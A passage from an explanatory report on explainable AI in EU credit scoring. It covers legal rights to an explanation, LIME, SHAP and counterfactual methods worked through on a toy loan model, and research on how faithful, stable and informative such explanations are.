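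| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation of the procedure and principles that the bank actually applied | If the refusal is solely automated, or possibly if the employee draws strongly on the score | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, and a chance to express a view and contest the refusal | If the refusal counts as automated and the bank relies on the contract or consent exception | In force, with changes to the contract exception under negotiation |
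| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An explanation, a chance to express a view, and a review of the assessment and the decision | If any automated processing of personal data was part of the assessment, even if an employee decided | Applicable since 20 November 2026 in countries that have transposed it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision | Only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide this | Disputed, and possibly not applicable until December 2027 or later |
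| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Nothing | Only for people who work through a platform, in relation to that work | Transposed on time by only four countries |

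## Which explanation methods are available, and what does each one say?

The laws that entitle the loan applicant to an explanation don't prescribe a technical method for producing one, so the bank and its software supplier can choose from four main families of methods. Each family explains a different aspect of the decision, so they can give different figures for the same refusal and all be correct.

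| Family | Question it answers | Most useful to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly readable models, such as scorecards | How does the model calculate every score? | Anyone who has to check the model as a whole |
| Local approximations, such as LIME | How does the model behave for cases close to this one? | Developers who are looking for faults, and reviewers |
| Feature attributions, such as SHAP | How far did each input move this score from the average? | Reviewers, and providers who document a model |
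| Counterfactuals | What would have had to be different for another outcome? | The affected person |

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals are post-hoc explanations, which means that a separate method produces them after the model has calculated its output.

The model in the loan case is small enough to work through by hand. Its formula is:

Score = 0.3 + 0.2·I + 0.1·J + 0.2·I·J

I is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise. J is 1 for a permanent contract and 0 otherwise. Only four scores are possible:

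| | No permanent contract | Permanent contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| High income | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The applicant has a high income and no permanent contract, hence the 0.50.

### Models that people can read directly

A scorecard assigns points to facts about a person and adds them up. In lending, the model behind it is usually a logistic regression, which weights each input, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. This approach had become the industry default by the 1990s and, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), is still the default in regulated retail lending.

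*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of a criminal justice scorecard that uses five questions about age and past arrests to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Four of the answers can each add a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 1 corresponds to a risk of 50%, and a total of 2 to 73.1%. A learning algorithm chose the questions and the points, though the scorecard looks like something an expert wrote.

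Additive models are more flexible. They learn a curve for each input and add up the values, so income can matter a lot up to some level and very little beyond it. Some also include terms for pairs of inputs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes the general form as a constant plus one function for each input and one for each pair. The loan formula has this form, with 0.2·I·J as its only pairwise term.

Reading the formula reveals two things that a single score would not. Applicants without a permanent contract cannot score above 0.50, so they all fall below the bank's threshold of 0.60 and need an employee to approve the loan. A permanent contract also adds only 0.10 to the score of someone with a low income, but 0.30 to the score of someone with a high income. A loan officer might expect the opposite, since a high income could make up for an insecure job. The bank could reasonably ask the software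 company what evidence supports that pattern.

A real model of this type can be much harder to read. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that rule lists, decision trees and additive models become harder to follow as they grow. Koike finds that the pairwise functions in popular additive models have such irregular shapes that practitioners cannot meaningfully check them against what they know. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that such functions can produce patterns that contradict financial intuition.

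### Local approximations: LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) assumes that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Express the case in terms that people understand, such as whether a word is present in a text.
2. Create many variants of the case by changing some of these features at random.
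3. Run the model on each variant and record its output.
4. Give more weight to variants that are closer to the original case.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded outputs.

LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), and uses the weights in g as the explanation. L measures how badly g reproduces the original model f on variants of the input, weighted by their closeness π to that input, and Ω penalises g's complexity.

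With only four possible cases, the loan model needs no random sampling. Suppose the software company gives the applicant's own case a weight of 1, the two cases that differ in one input a weight of 1/4 each, and the case that differs in both a weight of 1/16. The best-fitting sum is then:

Approximate score = 0.268 + 0.24·I + 0.26·J

This gives the applicant 0.508, close to the true 0.50. The employee would learn that, for applicants like this one, contract status matters slightly more than income. But if the company weighted all four cases equally, the best fit would be 0.25 + 0.3·I + 0.2·J, and income would appear to matter more. The approximation has no term for the combination of income and contract, so the weights it gives to each depend on which cases count as close.

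LIME can be very good at exposing a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. A developer who saw only the accuracy figure would probably have trusted the classifier.

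### Feature attributions: SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between one score and an average score and divides it among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it from Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory.

The calculation starts from a base value, the average score in a comparison group. It then reveals the person's inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. The order can affect the result, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. For input i, the formula is:

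φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, so each counts for one half.

Suppose the software company uses a comparison group in which half the people have a high income and half have a permanent contract, independently of each other. All four cases are then equally common, and the average score is 0.50. Among people with a high income, the average is 0.65, the average of 0.50 and 0.80. Among people without a permanent contract, it is 0.40, the average of 0.30 and 0.50.

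| Order | Effect of income | Effect of contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 0.50 to 0.65: +0.15 | 0.65 to 0.50: −0.15 |
| Contract first | 0.40 to 0.50: +0.10 | 0.50 to 0.40: −0.10 |
| SHAP value (average) | +0.125 | −0.125 |

SHAP values always add up to the difference between the score and the base value, which here is the group average. This applicant's score equals that average, so the values sum to zero. They explain how the applicant reached an average score, but not why an average score leads to a refusal, which depends on the bank's threshold.

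Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up a score has three properties: the values add up exactly, a missing input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces the same values with a particular set of weights. Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation because each additional input doubles the number of sets S, so software usually approximates them for large models.

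To interpret "contract: −0.125" on a screen, the employee also needs to know the comparison group. If everyone in it had a permanent contract, and half still had a high income, the applicant's missing contract would count for −0.25. If nobody in it had one, the missing contract would count for zero, because the applicant would be no different from the group in that respect.

### Counterfactuals

The CJEU suggested that counterfactual explanations might be enough for profiling like CK's. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change next time. None of this requires describing the model's internal workings.

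To find a counterfactual, a program searches for a case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x but has the desired output y′. It minimises:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises outputs that miss the target, and the program increases λ until the output is close enough. The second part, d, is the distance between the two cases. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then adding up the results. This favours changes to only a few inputs, which are easier to explain.

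The choice of distance affects which counterfactuals the method produces. Wachter and colleagues tested it on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test score and race. With a simpler distance, one student's counterfactual included a race of 0.9, although the only valid values were 0 (white) and 1 (Black). With the better distance and race restricted to valid values, one counterfactual was that a Black student would have had an average predicted grade if they had been white and had scored 33.5 on the test. This is evidence that race affected the prediction. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the output depends.

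For the loan applicant, the search finds only one change that lifts the score above the threshold. Switching to a permanent contract, with income unchanged, would raise it from 0.50 to 0.80. Changing only the income to low would reduce it to 0.30, and changing both inputs would give 0.40.

This is useful to the applicant, but the counterfactual assumes that their income stays the same, and a new job may change it. If the applicant took a permanent job with a low income, their score would fall to 0.40. The counterfactual also describes the current model, which the bank may have replaced by the time the applicant finds a permanent job.

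Rudin objects that the smallest change is not the same for everyone. Someone may find it easier to pay off a debt than to change jobs, and the program cannot determine this from the data. Wachter and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by recommending several different counterfactuals, chosen with the person's circumstances in mind, but the loan model here produces only one.

Other explanations can give information that a counterfactual leaves out. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes "semi-factuals", which identify facts that would not have changed the outcome. For example, a low earner without a permanent contract could learn that a higher income alone would not have been enough. The paper also discusses explanations in the form of rules. The rule "If there is no permanent contract, the score is below 0.60" is true of every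 applicant. The bank employee should know this rule, but the counterfactual for one applicant does not reveal it.

### Why the contract counts for both 0.125 and 0.30

The SHAP value for the missing contract is −0.125, but gaining a permanent contract would raise the score by 0.30. Both figures are correct.

The two results differ mainly because they use different baselines. The counterfactual compares having no permanent contract with having one, while SHAP compares it with the group average. Half the group has a permanent contract, so SHAP measures only half the effect of having one.

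SHAP also averages over people with different incomes. A permanent contract is worth 0.30 to a high earner and 0.10 to a low earner, or 0.20 on average. When income comes first in the order, the applicant is already known to be a high earner, so the contract contributes half of 0.30, or 0.15. When the contract comes first, income is still unknown, so the contract contributes half of 0.20, or 0.10. SHAP averages these two values to get a contribution of 0.125.

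If the applicant obtained a permanent contract, the SHAP value for the contract would rise from −0.125 to +0.125. The value for income would also rise, from +0.125 to +0.175, because income counts for more when the contract is permanent. The two increases, 0.25 and 0.05, add up to the full 0.30.

Confusing the two figures could mislead the applicant. If the bank wrote that the missing contract lowered their score by 0.125, they might conclude that a permanent contract would raise it to 0.625, just above the threshold. If the threshold were 0.70, they would wrongly conclude that even a permanent contract was not enough, when it would raise their score to 0.80. The bank should use the SHAP values to tell the employee which facts raised or lowered the score, and the counterfactual to tell the applicant what would have changed the result.

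### How ten methods scored against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to establish which explanation methods suit which articles of the Act. They selected ten methods that work with any type of model and were discussed in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys. They left out models that people can read directly, but included decision trees and rules that imitate another model.

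A legal expert in the team worked out which properties each article requires of an explanation. On the expert's reading, an explanation under Article 86 should include all the inputs that mattered and no others, stay much the same for similar cases, and be short. The team then rated every method from 1 to 5 on seven such properties, four of which are shown in the table.

| Method | What it produces | Includes only inputs that mattered | Misses none that mattered | Stable | Short |
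| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | A share of the score for each input | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| RuleSHAP | If-then rules, selected with the help of SHAP values | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| RuleFit | If-then rules combined with weighted inputs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Decision tree | A tree of questions that imitates the model | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| PDP | The average output as one input changes | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
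| ICE | The same curve for each individual case | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| LIME | A weighted sum that imitates the model near one case | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Anchors | A short rule that is nearly always enough for the output | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| CEM | The few facts whose presence or absence decides the output | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| DiCE | Several different counterfactuals | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The team grouped the properties into faithfulness, robustness and complexity. To score a method for an article, they averaged its ratings within each group the article requires, then averaged the groups. Under Article 86, SHAP scores 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for complexity, or 0.80 overall. They excluded methods that do not fit an article's purpose. PDP, for example, describes a model only in general, so it cannot explain an individual decision under Article 86.

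| Part of the Act | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 86, explanation to the affected person | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14, information for deployers and reviewers | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

By the same formula, CEM and DiCE tie with RuleSHAP under Article 86, and LIME comes last with 0.40.

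These rankings are weakly supported because the ratings behind them are expert judgements, not measurements, and another team could easily arrive at different ones. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues then checked the literature and changed every one. The rankings stayed the same when the team varied the legal weight of each property, but that test did not vary the ratings themselves.

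Averaging also hides failures. Anchors gets the lowest possible rating for stability, which the team considers mandatory, yet it ranks second under Article 86 because its brevity raises its average. The scores also do not measure whether an explanation answers the applicant's question. SHAP scores higher than DiCE, but an applicant who wants to know what would have led to approval needs a counterfactual, which SHAP values do not provide. The scores are reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, but Sovrano and colleagues make clear that they do not prove compliance.

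### Should high-stakes decisions require readable models?

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can read. A black box here is a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. Even with its short formula, the loan model could be a black box if the software company refused to show it to the bank.

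Like Douglas, Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations only approximate complex models, since one that matched completely would be the model itself. Whether the mismatch is serious in practice is a question about faithfulness. Two other arguments apply even if the explanation is accurate:

- Reviewers often know things that are not in the data. An employee who can read the loan formula sees at once that it has no input for years of steady temporary work, so they know that the score does not yet reflect this.
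- Complicated models invite mistakes. COMPAS, a secret tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all cases contain an error.

Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate on tables of meaningful facts. On data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most. Being able to interpret the results helped the team far more, because they found and corrected faults in the data.

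The main reply is that accuracy matters to applicants too, since a less accurate model wrongly refuses more people or grants more loans that borrowers cannot repay. Accuracy is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A well-known 2015 comparison of 41 credit-scoring methods found that combining many models improved AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* uses that comparison as its baseline.

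More recent evidence suggests a smaller gap, or none:

- Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on 13 real datasets. Black boxes reached an average AUC of 0.917, an additive model 0.900 and a linear model 0.883.
- *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found practically no difference. An explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model, reached 0.8430, and the best black box reached 0.8440. The readable model also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the best black box took about 19 minutes.
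- Koike shows that the result can depend on pairs of inputs. In predicting bike rentals, additive models without pairs had a typical error of about 100. Adding unrestricted pairwise functions reduced it to between 49 and 58, and Koike's simpler, more readable ones reduced it to 66.

Selbæk and Hammer lean towards using black boxes with explanations. They built a predictor from SHAP values alone, and its AUC of 0.895 was close to the additive model's. A bank could therefore keep the more accurate black box and lose little of what a readable model would have shown. But their additive model had no pairwise terms, and they attribute the black box's remaining advantage to such combinations of inputs. A readable model with a few pairwise terms might have closed part of the gap. Selbæk and Hammer also accept that their figures do not measure how well people can audit or contest a decision.

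No single type of readable model is best everywhere. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions such as loan repayment, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, and most of the others were hard to tell apart in performance. A bank that finds one readable model inaccurate has therefore not shown that it needs a black box. Readable models may also have to compete with better black boxes. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark with 51 datasets, found that newer neural networks match or outperform boosted decision trees, a popular type of black box.

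The stricter of Rudin's two proposed rules would ban a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. Its effect would depend heavily on how "equally" is defined. The cardiovascular study set a margin of 0.005 in advance, and by that standard the 0.017 gap in Selbæk and Hammer's comparison would be large enough to allow a black box. A company could also meet the rule with an additive model that nobody can follow in practice.

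The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are for the same task. This rule is easier to defend for credit scoring, where the evidence suggests that the difference in accuracy is often small and the company would only have to run a comparison. The result would also fit easily into the technical documentation that the AI Act already requires. Even without such a rule, the bank can ask for the comparison before it buys the model.

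## Are explanations of scoring models faithful to the model?

Software can calculate an explanation correctly and still leave a reviewer or an applicant with a false idea of the model. The loan model has only four possible scores, so the bank can check any explanation of it by hand. A commercial model may use hundreds of inputs, and the bank then depends on the explanation software. Researchers have no agreed test of whether such an explanation is accurate, and popular methods often give conflicting explanations of the same case.

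### Faithfulness, stability and informativeness

An explanation can fail in at least three ways, and each corresponds to a property that researchers try to define and measure:

- Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what in fact produced the output. For Sovrano and colleagues, a faithful explanation includes only inputs that influenced the output and leaves out none that did. If the model discriminates, a faithful explanation shows it.
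- Stability is whether an explanation stays much the same for small changes in the case. If the loan applicant earned €10 more a month, the main reason for the score should not switch from contract status to income.
- Informativeness is whether an explanation reveals anything about the model beyond the score itself. "Your score is 0.50 because the model calculated 0.50" is perfectly faithful, but the applicant learns nothing from it.

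Stability is no evidence of faithfulness. Software that named income as the main reason for every refusal would be completely stable, and often wrong.

### How researchers test faithfulness

The most direct test is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. The result depends on what replaces them. In the invented case, the model treats an empty contract field as "no permanent contract". Deleting the applicant's contract status would leave the score at 0.50, so the test would wrongly suggest that the model ignores it. Entering a permanent contract instead would raise the score by 0.30.

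The Remove and Retrain method avoids such artificial gaps by training a new model without the inputs in question. If those inputs mattered, the new model should perform worse. Krishna, Han and colleagues object in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that people who need explanations often have no access to the model. The method also tests a different model from the one that made the decision. A new credit model trained without contract status might instead rely on how long someone has been in their job and perform almost as well.

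Researchers can also build a model whose logic they know and check whether an explanation recovers it. For most real black boxes, nobody knows the correct explanation, and even knowing the whole model may not be enough to determine it. The loan formula, for example, contains the term 0.2·I·J, which adds 0.2 only when a high income and a permanent contract occur together. The formula doesn't determine how much of that 0.2 belongs to income and how much to the contract. SHAP divides it by its own rule, and another method could reasonably divide it differently. Additive models without combined terms don't have this problem, and for them SHAP returns exactly what each input contributes relative to the average.

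More modest checks test only whether an explanation changes when the model does. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, accept that such checks can exclude unreasonable explanation methods. But they argue that nobody can establish which of two plausible explanations is more correct, because there is no true explanation to compare them with. Similarly, Sovrano and colleagues relied on expert ratings because they found no measure that works for every method.

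### The same refusal with another comparison group

In the original SHAP calculation, half the comparison group had a permanent contract. Suppose the software company switches to a group in which 80% have a permanent contract and half still have a high income.

The group average rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If SHAP reveals income first, the expected score rises from 0.56 to 0.74, the average for high earners in this group, then falls to 0.50 when SHAP reveals the missing contract. Income gets +0.18 and the contract gets −0.24. If SHAP reveals the contract first, the expected score falls from 0.56 to 0.40, then rises to 0.50, so the contract gets −0.16 and income gets +0.10. Averaging over the two orders gives +0.14 for income and −0.20 for the contract.

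| Share of the group with a permanent contract | Group average | SHAP value for income | SHAP value for contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.44 | +0.11 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| 80% | 0.56 | +0.14 | −0.20 |

The model, application, score and refusal are the same in every row, but the missing contract is a minor factor in the top row and the largest in the bottom row. All the rows are correct, and they differ because each compares the applicant with different people.

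Bordt and colleagues built a more extreme example with two population groups. When they compared a member of one group with that group alone, SHAP attributed the result almost entirely to one input, but when they used the whole population, it attributed most of the result to another. They see no clear criteria for choosing the right comparison group in credit lending. Sensible options include recent applicants and people whose loans the bank approved, but they answer different questions, and the AI Act does not prescribe one.

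### Methods that disagree about the same case

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

The team then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. These included German Credit, which has 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants, and a dataset with seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. The team compared which inputs each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether it showed them raising or lowering the model's output. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to rank inputs in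 opposite orders for some people. The methods generally disagreed more on the credit data, perhaps because more inputs allow more possible rankings.

In a separate study, the team showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched the person's intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because, if a model has learned something strange, the explanation that reveals it will look less intuitive than one that misses it. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements at work, half resolved them with personal rules of thumb and 36% had no way to resolve them.

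These results do not prove that any particular method is unfaithful, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. But 24 of the 25 data scientists allowed for this. They expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most and in which direction, but not on the exact figures. The bank employee would probably see only one method's result and never learn that another method gave a different main reason.

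The study dates from 2022, and later work has not removed the problem. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would give the bank fewer conflicting explanations, but methods that agree can all be wrong about the model.

LIME can explain the same refusal differently when the bank runs it twice, because it creates its variants of the case at random. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) raises this weakness in connection with credit risk. The stability of the explanations also depends on the type of model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations on German Credit data, with higher scores for more stable explanations. Explanations of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.791. Those of LightGBM, which builds trees that correct each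 other's errors, scored 0.636.

Studies disagree about how stable SHAP's explanations are. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* found SHAP more stable than LIME throughout, and Sovrano and colleagues rated its stability 4 out of 5. But *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both methods highly unstable on a neural network. On one dataset, SHAP scored 13.50 out of 100 and LIME 17.77, while DeepLIFT, another attribution method, scored 85.03. These studies used different models and measures, so they do not establish how stable SHAP is in general. The software company should test stability on the model it sells.

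### When the bank and the applicant want different things

The freedom to choose among explanations matters most when the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests, which Bordt and colleagues call an adversarial context. A refused loan is one of their main examples. The applicant may want to use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so the bank benefits from one that is hard to challenge. A developer looking for faults in their own model has no such motive, and Bordt and colleagues consider post-hoc explanations useful for that purpose.

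Their argument does not require the bank to lie. It can select a convenient explanation by choosing the method, its settings, the comparison group or the model itself. They support this with several experiments:

- On German Credit data, a common type of black box allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
- For a typical person in that dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision.
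- On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but could have quite different SHAP values even where they agreed.
- On breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same model trained on random labels.

The breast cancer result is the most troubling for a reviewer, because it means an explanation can look normal even when the model has learned nothing useful. Developers can also deliberately build systems that give misleading explanations.

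Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who can run the model should ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly, for instance by measuring whether it refuses one group more often. This is good advice for a market surveillance authority, but it doesn't help the loan applicant, who cannot run the model and, without an explanation, would have no account of the refusal.

If the software company fixes the method, settings and comparison group before sale and describes them in the instructions for use, the bank cannot pick a convenient explanation for one applicant. The company could still choose a method that generally makes its model look sensible.

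### Explanations that rule nothing out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a limitation that remains even if everyone is honest and the software makes no errors. Their definition of informativeness works by elimination:

1. Start with every model that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees.
2. Keep those that give this person the same score as the real model. Call this set P.
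3. From P, keep those that also give the same explanation. Call this set E.
4. Draw a random sample S of other people, and compare the combinations of scores that the models in P and E could give them.

The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample:

Pr(E on S is strictly smaller than P on S) > 0

When a sample is drawn at random, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out at least one combination of scores that was possible before.

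The alternative model below gives the applicant the same score as the loan model. With the original comparison group, it also gives the same SHAP values, +0.125 for income and −0.125 for the contract, so this explanation cannot rule it out.

| | Loan model | Alternative model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income, no permanent contract | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Low income, permanent contract | 0.40 | 1.00 |
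| High income, no permanent contract (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High income, permanent contract | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A permanent contract would raise the applicant's score to 0.80 under the loan model but would not change it under the alternative. The alternative is absurd as a credit model, but the SHAP values alone do not rule it out. They rule out many other models, including any whose four scores do not average 0.50, so they count as informative in this small example.

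For complex models, explanations may not provide even this much information. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. This is because one person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its scores for cases that share at least one exact value with that person, such as an income of €3,417.52. A deep enough tree can isolate each of any finite number of other people in a tiny region and give them any scores without changing these SHAP values, so the explanation provides no information about how the model scores those people.

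The result also holds for additive models built from such trees, so using a readable model does not by itself avoid the problem. In an additive model, a SHAP value correctly gives one point on the curve for an input, but the curve could have any shape elsewhere. The bank would need to show the whole curve. SHAP values become informative if the recipient knows that the model is a tree of limited depth.

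If the software that generates a counterfactual just finds some case with a different outcome, the recipient learns only about that case. If it guarantees the nearest such case, the recipient also knows that anyone closer to the applicant than that case gets the same outcome as the applicant. Search programs rarely guarantee this, though a program can do so for the loan model by checking all four cases.

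If one SHAP explanation is uninformative for a class of models, any finite number of them is also uninformative. Refused applicants who pooled the explanations in their letters still could not be certain how the bank's model treats anyone else.

These theorems undermine explanations less in practice than they may seem to, because they concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty. A bank is unlikely to use a model that gives arbitrary scores to isolated people. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding faults, and they leave a probabilistic version of the theorems to future research. Their proofs also assume inputs that vary continuously, whereas credit data contains many yes-or-no facts.

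However, informativeness is a weak requirement. An explanation meets it if it rules out even a little, and Günther and colleagues call this necessary but by no means sufficient. A refused applicant who wants to plan based on an explanation also needs to know how the model behaves in similar cases.

### Explanation Cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes supplying those facts in an Explanation Card, which combines an ordinary explanation with tests of how far it holds and a plain statement of what the reader may conclude. The provider, who has access to the model, runs the tests. The proposal shares several authors with the informativeness proofs, and two of them also worked on the 2022 critique by Bordt and colleagues, so it is partly an answer to their own objections.

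In the loan example, a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank learns that she would have been approved with $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that saving more than $14,000 would not count against her and that being two years older will not change the result. She may also assume that the same advice applies to people like her. A counterfactual alone does not support any of these assumptions.

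The sample card uses a decision tree trained on historical German credit data, with amounts in Deutsche Marks. It covers four points:

- The applicant was refused for lack of savings and should save 100 DM.
- This advice holds as long as savings are above 100 DM and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other facts, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.
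- Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

The warning about the checking account is especially useful because someone trying to put their finances in order might well open one, and could then lose the approval they expected from the counterfactual.

This wording summarizes two mathematical conditions. A counterfactual is stable if the model approves every value in some range around it. It is stable around the input if the model refuses everyone in some range around the applicant, but would approve them all after the same change. For continuous models, a counterfactual is informative if and only if it meets at least one of these conditions. Knowing only that even higher savings would also lead to approval is not enough.

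In the invented loan case, a card for the applicant could be short:

> Your score was 0.50. With a permanent contract it would have been 0.80, which is above our threshold of 0.60. This holds only if your income stays in the high band. In the low band, your score with a permanent contract would be 0.40. Everyone with a high income and no permanent contract gets the same score as you. We may have changed the model by the time you apply again.

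The SHAP card is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and a chart of many patients shows these values rising with age. The doctor might conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older. That can be wrong, because changing his age may also change the SHAP values of his symptoms. In one of the paper's examples, the chart rises with age while the patient's predicted risk falls.

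To reveal such cases, the card plots the SHAP values for age of the 50 most similar patients. It then varies each patient's age in the model, leaves everything else unchanged, and draws dotted lines at the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can use the chart as a rough guide to the effect of age only if the lines are close together.

The theorem behind this card concerns local stability, which means that each SHAP value stays within a set tolerance for everyone in a region around the person. SHAP values add up to the score minus the average, so scores in that region can differ from the person's score by no more than the sum of the tolerances. If the tolerances added up to 0.10 for the loan applicant, who scores 0.50, everyone in the region would score between 0.40 and 0.60. For scores between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees that a locally stable explanation is informative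 if the tolerances are small enough. For a score of 0.50, they only have to add up to less than 0.50. An explanation with a total tolerance of 0.49 would therefore count as informative even though similar applicants could score anything from 0.01 to 0.99.

### What the cards cannot repair

A card can show that an explanation is unreliable, but it can't fix the problem. The range in which a counterfactual holds may be too small to use, and the dotted lines on a SHAP card may be so far apart that the chart is useless for the doctor's purpose. The paper acknowledges this, and a clear warning is still better for a reviewer than a chart that shows no uncertainty.

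Other weaknesses concern how providers would make the cards. The sample loan card explains a decision tree, where a program can read the stable range from the branches. People need the cards most for black-box models, but the paper does not demonstrate a loan card for one. For SHAP, the theorem requires stability for everyone who could fall in the region, while the stability on the card is tested on people in a dataset. The "similar" patients on the full sample card are between 29 and 62 years old, so some are not very similar.

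The provider still chooses the method, the comparison group and the region, so much of the problem that Bordt and colleagues describe remains. It is also unknown whether the cards reduce misunderstandings, because the team has not tested them on users.

The paper argues that the cards could help providers comply with the parts of Article 13 of the AI Act on explaining and interpreting outputs. A card helps people explain and interpret an individual output, and it discloses the limits of the explanation. The provider cannot write a loan applicant's card before selling the software, but it can include a text template in the software and explain in the instructions how to read the result.

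This is a sensible use of the cards, though Article 13 does not require them. The design duty in Article 13(1) is probably their strongest legal support. An employee who takes −0.125 to mean that a permanent contract would add 0.125 has misinterpreted the output, and a card could prevent that mistake.

### Does the law need a faithful explanation?

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* challenges the assumption that a refused applicant mainly needs a description of the model. It distinguishes how someone reaches a conclusion from how they justify it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to disclose which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report that the expert decided, and the paper argues that the same applies to a bank that relies on a score. It calls this approach "justifiable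 AI".

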